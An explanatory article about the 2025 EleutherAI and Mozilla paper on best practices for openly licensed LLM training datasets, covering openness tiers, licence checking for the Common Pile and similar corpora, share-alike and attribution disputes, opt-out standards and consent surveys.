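# "Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training": the 2025 EleutherAI and Mozilla paper, its advice and its reception

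## Where the paper came from and what it counts as an open dataset

*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), by Baack, Biderman and colleagues, advises people who assemble text to train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its 39 authors want more of that text to be free for anyone to use, change and share, and they describe how to find, clean, document and release it. Mozilla, best known for the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, led the work. The paper grew out of a one-day meeting in Amsterdam in June 2024.

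A language model first learns to predict the next token (usually a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, called its pretraining corpus. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but most of its knowledge of the world comes from the corpus. Most large corpora draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit public archive of web pages. They are too large for anyone to read in full, and the web portion of one corpus the paper describes contained about 222 billion words.

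Developers used to disclose what was in their training data. Baack and colleagues recall that Google did so for its T5 model and Meta for the first LLaMA. By 2025, however, outsiders knew little about the data behind the most popular models. The paper traces this change to many companies training on text without its owners' permission. Writers and artists object, and some sue. The risk of being sued discourages both companies and public-interest developers from disclosing their sources. This leaves researchers and auditors unable to check what a model was trained on, as well as novelists who want to know whether their books were included.

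Baack and colleagues propose training on text that anyone may lawfully use, which would remove the legal motive for keeping training data secret. They knew of no model trained on such text "at a meaningful scale". They do not define that scale, and they mention elsewhere that one company had already trained models this way.

The argument is weakest where it attributes secrecy to lawsuits. The paper's introduction lists the suits as one of several factors, and Mozilla's account of the meeting cites competitive pressure alongside legal risk. A company that hides its training data from rivals would presumably keep hiding it even if every document were free to use. The argument therefore applies less to the largest developers than to smaller ones. EleutherAI had heard from several organisations that wanted to use the Pile, its 2020 corpus, but could not for legal, ethical or other reasons.

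The paper reports that the EU and Japan allow training on unlicensed text under certain restrictions and that the position in the United States is ambiguous, which it still is. Writing for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) rejected a start-up's claim of fair use in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* because the start-up had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's editorial summaries. Fair use is the US doctrine that excuses some copying without permission. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The fair-use question in the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft was still before a trial judge in Manhattan when Hendrix (2026) described them in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* in November.

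### The meeting and the document

Mozilla and EleutherAI held the Dataset Convening on 11 June 2024, borrowing the format from a meeting on openness in AI that Mozilla had run with Columbia University that February. They count 30 scholars and practitioners, but the list Mozilla published has 35 names, including some remote contributors. Nine worked for or advised Mozilla or its affiliates, and four came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Others came from AI start-ups, research institutes such as the Alan Turing Institute, and Creative Commons, the organisation that writes the best-known open licences. The list includes nobody from a publisher, a newspaper or a writers' union, although the paper tells builders to engage with unions representing writers and artists. It also includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

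The group worked from three datasets. One was EleutherAI's Common Pile, an English corpus that was then unfinished and came out in June 2025. The other two, both from the French company Pleias, were Common Corpus, a multilingual collection, and YouTube-Commons, a set of video transcripts. EleutherAI brought a technical briefing on the Common Pile and opened a public consultation on it. According to Mozilla, participants raised the same problems in almost every discussion: extracting text from PDFs, checking metadata by hand, working out a document's legal status in several countries, and deciding what to do when someone withdraws consent. They compared their position with the early days of open-source software, when shared licences and documents gave a scattered community a common language, and wanted to produce something similar for data.

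In July 2024 Mozilla promised a paper to go with these shared materials. Baack and colleagues posted it on arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 14 January 2025. The paper lists its authors in three ranked groups, alphabetically within each: four project leads (Stefan Baack and Kasia Odrozek of Mozilla, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI), 13 "top contributors" and 22 contributors. Of the 35 people on Mozilla's list, 32 became authors, along with seven others, including Biderman.

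The paper's subtitle describes it as proceedings, and it is best read that way. Baack and colleagues wanted to record a consensus that was "starting to emerge" and say they do not aim to be comprehensive. They ran no experiment, and the few measurements come from an appendix on how EleutherAI was checking copyright records for the Common Pile. They largely wrote about their own work. The Common Pile, Common Corpus and Hugging Face's FineWeb all appear as examples of good practice, and people from all three teams are on the author list.

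"Best practice" here means what a group of experienced dataset builders was prepared to recommend. Few others have tried to build open datasets, so they are the right people to ask about what makes the work hard. But the paper has no data on whether following its advice leads to better models or to fewer complaints from the people whose text is used.

### Three tiers of openness

People in AI use "open" to mean several things, and Baack and colleagues distinguish three. A dataset is replicable if its makers disclose their sources and processing steps in enough detail for an outsider to build a substantially similar one. It is open access if anyone can download it freely, with no claim that the contents are properly licensed. It is openly licensed if anyone may use, change and share the dataset and every item in it for any purpose. The wording of this last definition follows the Open Definition,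 a standard from the Open Knowledge Foundation.

Text can pass the licence test in two ways. It may be in the public domain, because its copyright expired, never applied or was given up by the owner. Or it may be under copyright, with the owner granting everyone the freedoms the test requires, for instance through the Creative Commons licence CC BY, which requires credit. A share-alike licence such as CC BY-SA also requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to do so on the same terms. EleutherAI accepts these licences for the Common Pile, so Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange qualify. Mozilla comes close to describing such a corpus as free of "copyrighted material", which is imprecise, because much of the text is copyrighted and included with its owners' permission.

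The paper stacks the three properties into tiers:

| Tier | What a user gets | Examples in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documentation good enough to rebuild the dataset | C4, mC4 |
| 2 | The documentation and a free download | The Pile, Dolma, FineWeb |
| 3, "fully open" | The documentation, the download, and open licences on the collection and everything in it | Common Pile, Common Corpus |

C4 (misprinted as "CR4" in the paper's figure) was originally documented but not available. Google released the code and other information needed to build this collection of web text, but users had to build it themselves. The Pile can be downloaded, but EleutherAI said openly that it contained unlicensed data that was already in wide use. Whether the third-tier examples belong in that tier depends on how well their makers checked the licences. The Common Pile's placement was a forecast, because EleutherAI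 had not finished the dataset.

Each tier keeps the requirements of the one below, so all of them require documentation. Even a collection of perfectly licensed books doesn't qualify for any tier without a record of their provenance (where each came from, who made it and on what terms the builder obtained it). That seems sensible, because without such a record an outsider would have to take the licences on trust.

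The bottom tier resembles the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, which calls for developers to share enough information about their data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Mozilla Foundation's *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), a web page introducing the paper, presents the tiers as going further than that definition.

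The paper does not always use its terms consistently. A later list describes the Common Pile as made up only of public domain and "open access" data, though "open access" as the paper defines it implies nothing about licences. In another passage, the term means the practice of publishing research free online. The tier, rather than the adjective, shows what a given dataset permits.

### Why Dolma is not openly licensed

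Dolma, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), sits in the second tier, though according to Baack and colleagues many people believe that it belongs in the third. The mistake is easy to make because AI2 released Dolma under ODC-By, an open licence for databases that requires users to credit the source, and people who see an open licence may look no further.

But a dataset has two layers of rights. AI2 gathered, filtered and arranged the documents, and in some jurisdictions that work creates rights in the arrangement. The paper gives the EU's database right as an example. AI2 can license those rights as permissively as it likes, but this gives it no rights over the documents themselves, which belong to whoever wrote or published them.

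Suppose a corpus of this kind contains a newspaper article. The collection licence lets a developer copy the selection of documents, but permission to copy the article itself has to come from the newspaper, unless the law supplies an exception such as fair use. The same applies to the other documents in the corpus, so the open licence on the collection covers very little of what a developer needs. Training involves both the collection and the documents in it, so "licensing" in the paper refers to both.

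The same reasoning applies to datasets that leave out material a model learns from. LAION, a well-known dataset for training image models, pairs captions with the web addresses of pictures but does not contain the pictures. An open licence on the list of addresses would leave the pictures as protected as before. Baack and colleagues therefore consider the licences of everything that training requires, whether or not the official download includes it.

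This does not make Dolma a case of licence laundering, which means redistributing a copyrighted work under an open licence that the distributor had no right to grant. Dolma's ODC-By licence validly covers the collection, and the error arises when readers assume it also covers the contents.

### Openness, law and ethics

Baack and colleagues say that a third-tier dataset is not necessarily lawful or fair to everyone concerned. They treat openness, legal compliance and ethics as separate matters that overlap and sometimes compete.

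Datasets are subject to privacy and contract law as well as copyright. A page under a valid CC BY licence can still raise privacy problems if it contains somebody's phone number. Courts are still working out how old law applies to new technology, so compliance is not a simple yes or no. Everyone who builds a dataset takes on some legal risk, and a volunteer project and a large company may reasonably make different choices about the same document.

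Ethics is broader still, covering justice, the distribution of resources and redress for harm. Common Corpus illustrates this, although the paper discusses it elsewhere for another purpose. Its first release consisted of public domain works, mostly published before 1884. Some of the libraries and archives that had digitised such works were still wary of it, because Pleias was using their scans in ways they did not control. A copyright check would not have revealed this concern. Less openness can also be the better choice. Some participants at the convening had put their datasets behind gated access, releasing them only to users who identify themselves and accept conditions, because the people in the data had asked for it.

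### Five obstacles, seven principles and one conflict

The paper lists five challenges for anyone who aims at the top tier. Copyright law differs between countries and changes over time. Licence information is incomplete, and a Creative Commons notice on a web page may cover only one photograph. A public domain work may be unavailable because nobody has digitised it or because whoever did restricts access. Volunteer projects often have no legal entity to answer for them if someone sues. The fifth challenge is to find a policy that keeps public domain text from being enclosed in private collections without strengthening the companies that already dominate the market.

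Against these Baack and colleagues set seven principles:

- foster a competitive LLM ecosystem
- enable accountability and transparency through reproducibility
- minimise harms and enable preference signals
- support and improve diversity, above all of languages and cultures
- strive for reciprocity, so that the people who supply data get something back
- work with like-minded groups such as Wikipedia and libraries
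- preserve data for the long term

A preference signal is a machine-readable statement by a website or rights holder about how others may use its content. It works only if the crawler, the program that collects the pages, follows it. An opt-out is a refusal to allow use, which a person can make before the content is collected or after the dataset is released.

Most of these aims are compatible, but "Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training" acknowledges that reproducibility conflicts with opt-outs, because a dataset can't stay verifiably identical over time if individuals can have their data removed at any point.

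Identical datasets are useful for comparing models and for auditing them. If two laboratories train models on the same corpus and one model turns out better, the text cannot be the reason, so researchers can look for the cause in how each laboratory built and trained its model. But if a writer withdraws her essays after the first laboratory has finished and before the second begins, the two models are trained on different texts. One deletion will hardly matter, but thousands might. An auditor who wants to confirm what the first model was trained on also needs the removed essays. The dataset's builder could keep the old version online for the auditor, but then the essays would not really have been withdrawn.

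Baack and colleagues recommend that dataset builders plan for removals from the start, and they warn that removals without good documentation could damage both reproducibility and transparency. Documentation helps later researchers see that text is missing, but it does not restore the text. The paper's two main case studies differ on whether a dataset should change after publication. EleutherAI wanted a standard corpus that researchers could reuse for years, and had no plans to change the Common Pile once it was published. Pleias wanted a community to keep revising and extending Common Corpus, roughly as Wikipedia's editors do with its articles.

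## Finding text and proving that it is free to use

A builder aiming for the top tier has to choose sources, establish that each item is free to use, and extract clean text from large numbers of web pages and scans. Baack and colleagues give advice on all three tasks. Establishing the licences is the hardest, and builders disagree about how much checking is enough and which licences are acceptable.

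### Choosing, recording and cleaning

Baack and colleagues advise builders to choose each source for what it adds, explain the choice in the documentation, and avoid padding the corpus with low-quality text. For every item, builders should record the web address, the crawl date, the licence and how they determined the licence. Baack and colleagues recommend SPDX identifiers, standard short licence codes (such as "CC-BY-4.0") that software can sort. The date matters because owners change their licences. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, the paper released with the finished corpus, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) warn that they collected their data in late 2024 and that some of the licence information may be out of date.

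*The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) describes KL3M, a corpus of mostly US government and legal documents with unusually full records. The corpus stores each original file with its source, its legal status and a cryptographic hash, which can show whether the file has been altered. The cleaned text links back to the original, so a reader can check a passage from a 1951 handbook for loggers against the 168-page scan it came from.

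Scans need the most cleaning, because optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of pages into text, makes mistakes. Kandpal and colleagues discarded documents with so many OCR errors that their words looked improbable as English. Pleias instead trained a model to correct the errors, but Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Common Corpus* that it may rewrite the text on badly damaged pages rather than correct it.

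Baack and colleagues argue that the common claim to keep only "high-quality" text means nothing until the builder says what the text is for. They want builders to publish the code and the reasons for every filter. Two later projects show how much the meaning of "high-quality" can vary. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each of their larger sources and gave more weight to the sources whose models did well on standard tests. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes text collected for GPT-NL, a Dutch model funded by the country's Ministry of Economic Affairs. The team wanted a model that would interpret documents supplied to it rather than recall facts, so they did not need broad coverage of the web. They also kept archives containing a lot of harmful language for what they record about Dutch history.

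Filters can remove useful text. Baack and colleagues give the example of a word blocklist meant to catch obscenity, which may also remove medical articles about anatomy. They suggest that builders sometimes label doubtful text instead of deleting it, so that users can decide whether to keep it. The Dutch team had a similar problem with language detection software, which may score dialects as less Dutch than the standard language. The team read samples close to the cut-off before choosing a threshold for each source.

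The paper also advises caution with synthetic data, meaning text that a model has generated. Builders who use it should check it for accuracy and publish the source material, the prompts and the name of the model. Kandpal and colleagues left such text out because nobody has established whether a developer may put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. Van Oort and colleagues accept synthetic text if the facts in it come from a suitably licensed source. They turned entries from Wikidata, a free database of facts, into Dutch sentences and had Phi-4, a Microsoft model, rephrase them.

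The GPT-NL project went against the paper's advice on machine translation. Baack and colleagues tell builders not to rely heavily on it to add languages, because the results are often bad and miss what is specific to a culture. Van Oort and colleagues machine-translated English and Spanish transcripts from YouTube-Commons into Dutch. These make up 6.2 billion of the corpus's 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, about 17%, and only the records of municipal councils contribute more. The warning applies most strongly to languages much smaller than Dutch, and the team wanted text by many different authors, but translated transcripts can't teach a model much about how Dutch people talk.

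Langlais and colleagues list the paper's recommendations that Common Corpus follows and state that their data "was never machine-translated". That is hard to reconcile with Baack and colleagues' account, which lists automatic translations among the contents of YouTube-Commons.

### Books whose owners did not renew

Old books are the simplest case, since US copyright in them has expired. But they reflect the language and prejudices of their time, so EleutherAI also looked for newer ones. US copyright in books published before 1964 ended after a short first term unless the owner applied to renew it. Many owners never did, so their books are now free to use.

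Baack and colleagues wrongly say that copyright had to be renewed after 20 years. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Extension of Copyright Terms*, the first term lasted 28 years and renewal was due in the 28th. A book copyrighted in July 1950 became free to use at the end of 1978 if nobody renewed its copyright, and otherwise stays protected until the end of 2045. Anyone who searched the records for 1970 would find no renewal and might wrongly declare the book free to use. The error probably did no harm at EleutherAI, because Baack and colleagues explain that under their method a wrong date alone cannot cause a book to be classified as public domain.

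The method compares two lists that the New York Public Library digitised, one of copyright registrations and one of renewals. If a renewal matches a book's registration, the book may still be protected. Otherwise, EleutherAI presumes that it is free to use. A missed match is therefore the dangerous mistake, because it could lead EleutherAI to treat a protected book as free. Matches can be missed because the scans contain OCR errors, people filled in the forms incorrectly, and the Copyright Office changed its numbering several times, so a registration number may not be unique.

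Some renewal records are loose text with no separate fields for title or number. EleutherAI used a language model to extract the details and tested it on records where it already had them in structured form. The model got 96.58% of titles and 97.20% of registration numbers right. Baack and colleagues reason that a renewed book slips through only if the model gets both wrong. The two error rates are 3.42% and 2.80%, and if the errors are independent, the chance of both is their product:

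0.0342 × 0.0280 ≈ 0.00096, or about 0.096%

Applied to 424,059 books, this gives about 406 mistakes. Baack and colleagues cut the rate to 0.09% and arrive at about 380.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a smudged scan or a badly completed form could easily spoil both the title and the number. In the worst case, every record with a wrong number also has a wrong title, so both fail in 2.8% of cases. That would mean 11,874 books, nearly 30 times as many. The true figure presumably lies between the two. EleutherAI could have narrowed the range by counting the test records on which the model got both details wrong, but the paper reports only the separate rates. Neither total is exact, because this mistake can only happen to books whose owners renewed.

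EleutherAI believed it had identified about 500,000 free-to-use books in this way, close to the library's estimate of 480,000, but it didn't know how many had been scanned. This didn't affect the first release of the Common Pile, whose books came from established collections such as Project Gutenberg, the Library of Congress and a set of works published before 1929.

### Creative Commons notices on web pages

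For web text, EleutherAI searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for the standard code that marks a Creative Commons licence. It ignored other open licences because people word them in too many ways. About 260 million pages remained after filtering for quality. When Baack and colleagues wrote the paper, EleutherAI was still studying how often the licence notice applied only to one item on a page, such as a borrowed photograph.

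A licence notice on its own is clearly poor evidence that a site's text is free to use. For the released corpus, Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand the 1,000 web domains that contributed the most text, and kept only the 537 where they could confirm that the licence covered all the text. These figures count domains rather than pages, and smaller sites may differ. Searching for notices also misses text that is free, because many sites show their licence as an image badge, which software often fails to read. Some sites publish contradictions such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY". Kandpal and colleagues had found no reliable way to automate these checks.

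The GPT-NL project's tool reads the structure of each web page and records whether the licence appears in the hidden metadata, header, footer or body text, and whether several licences conflict. The position matters because a licence in the footer is more likely to apply to the whole site than a link in the middle of an article. Van Oort and colleagues ran the tool on seven crawls and published the results as C5, a collection of 149 billion tokens in eight languages.

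They used the licence's position on the page only as a first filter, because a CC BY notice in a footer may cover only the site's icons. For their own corpus, they kept pages with the licence in the header or footer, then checked by hand every domain with more than 250,000 words and dropped the rest. C5 has about 2.8 billion Dutch tokens, but only 37 million words of web text survived. Part of the drop comes from duplicates and from the project's refusal of share-alike text, but the result still shows how little web text is left when a builder tries to accept no false positives.

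Both teams therefore ended up having people check domains. Recording the position gives other builders evidence they can filter more or less strictly.

### Licences that nobody had the right to grant

Even a notice that covers the whole page may be the result of licence laundering, in which someone other than the copyright holder attaches a licence without permission. Parsing cannot detect this. Kandpal and colleagues therefore used only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They rejected OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers from which Common Corpus takes most of its scientific text. They also rejected YouTube-Commons, even though it was one of the case studies at the Amsterdam meeting.

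YouTube-Commons covers about two million videos that their uploaders marked CC BY, but anyone can upload someone else's film and mark it that way. When Baack and colleagues described the project, EleutherAI was also collecting videos by the uploader's stated licence and had not yet checked whether those licences were correct. For the release, the team hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that consistently publish original material, which supplied 1.1 million videos and more than 470,000 hours of speech. The team also removed volunteer-run wikis that were full of song lyrics or transcripts, and kept books from one catalogue of open-access books only if they had an open licence statement printed at the front or back.

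OpenAlex has a licence field for each paper, and Pleias used it as a filter. Kandpal and colleagues consider the field unreliable. However, they take the licences for 6.3 million papers in their own corpus from Semantic Scholar, another large index, so they too rely partly on an intermediary's records.

The Dutch corpus is stricter about some sources than others. Its web text was cut to 37 million words to be surer that it was free to use, but the corpus includes 48 billion English tokens from the OpenAlex portion of Common Corpus and the translated YouTube transcripts. If even 1% of the OpenAlex text were unlicensed, that would be far more text than the entire web collection.

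Bommarito and colleagues say they found a significant quantity of copyrighted or restrictively licensed text in a cursory look at Common Corpus. They give no count, so the claim is hard to assess. Langlais and colleagues have since published their criteria for deciding when a historical work is in the public domain, and say they record a source and licence for the vast majority of the corpus.

### The dispute over share-alike text

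Suppose that every licence is genuine. Builders still disagree about which ones permit training:

| Licence | Common Pile | KL3M | GPT-NL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 (the owner gives up copyright) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CC BY (credit required) | Yes | Only where giving credit is practical | Yes |
| CC BY-SA (credit, and the same terms for adaptations) | Yes | No | No |
| Licences that bar commercial use or adaptations | No | No | No |

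The third row is the important one because it determines whether a corpus can include Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. Redistributing share-alike text in a dataset causes little difficulty, since each document can keep its original licence, but training a model on that text does pose a problem.

Van Oort and colleagues say that a model might be an adaptation of its training text, because training transforms the text into the numbers that make up the model, and models sometimes memorise passages. If a court ruled that it was, anyone releasing a model trained on Wikipedia would have to use Wikipedia's licence, which a company selling the model may not want. They admit that the law is unsettled and chose to be cautious.

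Bommarito and colleagues, who made KL3M, share that worry, but they also think that developers cannot meet the requirement to give credit. Each Wikipedia article has many contributors who keep rights in what they wrote, so the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, can't waive the licence terms for them. When the researchers asked the foundation what a developer should do, it replied that a general notice to customers would not be enough and that notice would have to reach everyone with whom the content is shared. The researchers concede that this is only the foundation's reading, but they argue that using the text without meeting the licence could be a breach of contract, even if a court excused the copying as fair use.

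Whether share-alike terms apply to a model depends mainly on whether the model counts as an adaptation. If it doesn't, the strict projects didn't need to exclude Wikipedia. If it does, a developer using the Common Pile may be unable to comply with all its licences, because the corpus also contains textbooks under the GNU Free Documentation License, a different share-alike licence from Wikipedia's, and one model can hardly be released exclusively under each.

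A cautious policy limits the text that builders can use, though. KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents. GPT-NL's makers acknowledge that their public corpus has little recent information about the world, and they trained their model on about 25 billion more Dutch tokens, from news publishers and other partners, that they are not allowed to republish. Baack and colleagues mention the legal risk of share-alike text when they describe KL3M, which their co-author Jillian Bommarito helped create, but they do not tell builders which policy to adopt.

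### Giving credit at scale

Excluding share-alike text does not solve the problem of credit, because CC BY also requires credit. Michael Weinberg, who leads a centre on innovation law at New York University, raised this problem in *Do Open Datasets Matter* (2025), a few days after the Common Pile came out. He points out that developers need a licence only if fair use does not cover training. If they do need one, they have to follow its conditions, and most open licences require credit.

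A dataset builder can easily give credit by storing the author's name beside the text. Weinberg asks what credit would mean for a model trained on two trillion tokens, or for a single answer from that model. He doubts that a longer list of names would help, because credit requirements already scale badly in open-source software. Kandpal and colleagues partly agree, noting that tracing a model's output to the training text behind it is still a research problem. KL3M deals with the problem by using CC BY text only where one body, such as the European Union, can receive the credit for a whole collection.

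Weinberg also wonders how many wrongly licensed tokens it takes to spoil a dataset, and whether ten would be enough if Disney owned them. Alek Tarkowski replied a week later in Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025). He calls the concerns valid and says they come with any attempt to share material on this scale. He thinks the remedy is regulation that protects people from liability for trivial infringements. He still values the Common Pile as a principled effort, and credits its makers with reviewing licences work by work where others relied on declarations for whole collections.

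That praise is a little generous, because the team judged much of its web text by domain and its videos by channel. The protection Tarkowski proposes would help more with Weinberg's ten stray tokens than with missing credit. Using a billion correctly licensed words without naming any of the writers is more than a trivial mistake. Weinberg's objection seems partly right. An open licence removes the need to ask permission, but nobody has yet shown how a model would satisfy the licence's conditions, a problem that public domain text avoids.

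Developers often fail to pass on credit even when they need only copy a file. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined datasets and models on Hugging Face labelled with three common software licences, MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD. These licences let people do almost anything with a work if they keep the licence text and the copyright notice. Of 1,015 datasets, 96.5% lacked the licence text, as did 95.8% of 4,077 models. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both the text and a notice. Among applications on GitHub, where programmers have followed these conventions for years, the figure was 74.2%.

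The researchers found that even when a dataset had the proper documents, only about 28% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Fewer than 6% of applications kept the notice of a properly documented model. They argue that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence and leave the user without permission. An owner who had personally chosen the MIT label might struggle to persuade a court that the reuse was unlicensed, but a user who cannot find the owner's name still cannot give credit. This is a reason for dataset builders to go beyond the paper's advice on identifiers and save the full licence text and copyright notice with the code.

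## Consent, removal and the terms of release

A valid licence lets a dataset builder use a text, but the person who wrote it may still object to its being in a training set. Baack and colleagues want builders to look for such objections before collecting anything, and to give people a way to have text removed afterwards.

### Blocking and signalling

A website owner can block crawlers or ask them to stay away. Baack and colleagues cite, as an example of blocking, a one-click button for AI bots from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. When a blocked bot requests a page, Cloudflare refuses to send it. A crawler can ignore a request to stay away, known as a preference signal, and still fetch the page. The oldest preference signal is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site each named crawler should avoid.

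Blocking protects the owner better, but the paper warns that it shrinks the open web. Existing tools mostly let owners choose who may crawl a site, not how the text may be used. An owner who objects only to commercial chatbots may therefore block Common Crawl too, and researchers and nonprofits then lose access to the pages.

Some of the paper's other examples aimed at finer control. Creative Commons was working on signals that would let owners permit some AI uses and refuse others. Spawning, a start-up, ran a service that let developers look up which works their owners had withdrawn, and had connected it to Hugging Face. BigCode, the project behind a large code dataset called The Stack, lets programmers check whether their code is included and ask for its removal. It verifies requests through the programmer's GitHub account, which is reasonable evidence of who controls the code, but a novelist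 whose book someone else uploaded has no equivalent account.

### Opt-out standards in late 2026

Baack and colleagues wrote that EU law would require developers to adopt machine-readable opt-outs by August 2025, and hoped developers would settle on common ones. EU copyright law lets people copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner has reserved that right. The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but there are still no agreed common standards.

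A voluntary code of practice commits its signatories to obey robots.txt, along with other protocols that a standards body has adopted or that rights holders and developers agree on in talks run by the EU. The European Commission began those talks with a survey about seven protocols. Paul Keller, one of the paper's main contributors, answered it for his think tank, Open Future, in *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026). Two of the seven came from Spawning, and Keller reported in January that neither seemed to be actively maintained and that Spawning's tools were no longer publicly available. A third, TDMRep, had found few users beyond news publishers close to its development.

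The first workshop, in June 2026, ended in disagreement and the Commission delayed the second, according to *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article on a site run by a technology-industry lobby group. The group opposes TDMRep and complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, so it is not a neutral source. But Creative Commons also complains of "no agreed standard" in *Key Issues* (2026), an October outline of its position, and calls for one, together with an EU registry of opt-outs. The Commission was already finishing a study of a registry that would identify works by their digital fingerprints, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

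The EU's Court of Justice may not clarify soon whether the copyright exception covers the training of language models. A Hungarian court referred a publisher's case against Google that raises this question. On 3 November, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court that the questions about training were hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing suggested that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. The court does not have to follow his advice.

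Engineers have made more progress through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards and started a working group on AI preferences nearly two years ago. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains that the group has adopted two drafts, one defining terms such as "AI training" and the other showing how to state preferences in robots.txt. Neither draft is a standard yet. The group's members have mostly agreed on what counts as training and as search, but they still disagree about uses outside training, such as a chatbot consulting a page to answer a question.

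On 30 October 2026 Anthropic's Kevin Kelley proposed a simpler method in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, and Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would support it. A site adds a group of rules to robots.txt under a name that stands for AI training instead of a particular crawler. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example of a site that refuses training on everything except its press kit. Owners have to write the new group because existing rules addressed to all crawlers do not count.

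None of the companies was yet honouring the signal when they announced it. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI describes the effort as voluntary and promises to implement the signal "in the coming months". The IETF has not endorsed the draft, but Cooper thinks support from four such large companies could make it the standard in practice.

The proposal comes close to what Baack and colleagues wanted, since a site owner could refuse training and still let Common Crawl archive the site. But it works for dataset builders only if the refusal is kept with the text, because those who use Common Crawl's archive never visit the site and have to look up its robots.txt separately. Under such a system, it would matter more to follow the paper's advice to store the permissions for every item, along with the web headers and page metadata behind them.

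The status of the signals Creative Commons was planning is less clear. In its October outline, Creative Commons equates them with "conditional access" and lists them under access controls. That seems to move them from requests a crawler may ignore towards conditions it has to meet.

*Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board, also suggests leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping as one way to collect less personal data. That advice would apply to openly licensed pages as well.

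### Whether an open licence is consent

On consent, Kandpal and colleagues rely on the wording of the open licence. CC BY 4.0 lets people exercise its rights "in all media and formats whether now known or hereafter created", so the owner accepted in advance some uses that nobody had yet invented. Kandpal and colleagues do not quite claim that owners have already agreed, as builders of openly licensed datasets could. They concede that someone who chose an open licence may never have thought about language models, and they add in their announcement of the Common Pile that no widely used licence mentions AI.

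This is a fairly good legal argument, although the clause covers new media and formats, and training looks more like a new purpose. The licences EleutherAI accepts strengthen the argument because they allow use for any purpose. But neither the clause nor that permission shows that the owner agreed, in the ordinary sense, to training. Someone who posted recipes under CC BY in 2012 could not have known to refuse it.

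Some people whose writing is in the Common Pile never chose a licence for it. Kandpal and colleagues include comments from GitHub, whose terms of service give each comment the licence of the project it belongs to. Many scientists publish under open licences because open access mandates require it. US law places the writing of federal employees in the public domain regardless of their wishes.

Kandpal and colleagues call their use of openly licensed text a "first step" towards ethical datasets. That seems about right, because an open licence is good evidence that an owner accepts copying by strangers but weaker evidence that they accept training. A builder who wants stronger evidence of consent could also check openly licensed pages for refusals. Baack and colleagues tell builders to respect both licences and robots.txt. Taken literally, this means leaving out a CC BY page if its robots.txt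 disallows AI crawlers, even though the licence permits the use.

### How owners refuse

Refusals are hard to collect because owners express them in many places. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied CommonPool, the DataComp project's collection of 12.8 billion captioned image links from Common Crawl. They took two of its smaller releases, the larger with 128 million pairs, and kept only the English captions. They searched the captions, the text visible in the images and the hidden metadata for copyright notices. They also examined the terms of service and robots.txt files of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images.

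The researchers could still download 47.7 million English-captioned images from the larger release, and 1.22 million of these (about 2.6%) carried a notice. At that rate, the full collection would contain about 122 million images with notices. The three searches mostly found different images, so a builder who relied on only one would miss many notices. The researchers also inspected 955 images by hand and found watermarks on 106 (11%). Automatic detectors did badly on the same images.

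About 60% of the images from the top 50 domains came from domains whose terms prohibit scraping. This figure is a limited guide to photographers' wishes, because over 45% of these images were on content delivery networks or website hosting services, whose terms may have nothing to do with those wishes. A copyright notice is not a refusal either, since an owner who grants a CC BY licence keeps the copyright.

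The robots.txt results are better evidence of what site owners think about AI. Of the images from sites whose robots.txt file mentioned OpenAI's crawler, 93.1% came from sites that blocked it completely. For rules addressed to all crawlers, the equivalent share was 3.9%. But the software people use to download CommonPool's images does not identify itself as one of the blocked crawlers, so it can collect images that a site's owner has refused to OpenAI.

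Lee and colleagues also found that CommonPool still links to images on many sites that now block Common Crawl's crawler, although Common Crawl obeys robots.txt. They suspect the owners changed their minds after Common Crawl archived the pages. The study covers images, but people who build text datasets from old Common Crawl snapshots face the same problem.

In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked people whether companies should be free to train models on public data without the copyright holder's explicit consent. Their sample consisted of 76 AI researchers and developers and 212 members of the public:

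| Group | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and developers | 64% | 31% |
| Public | 90% | 4% |

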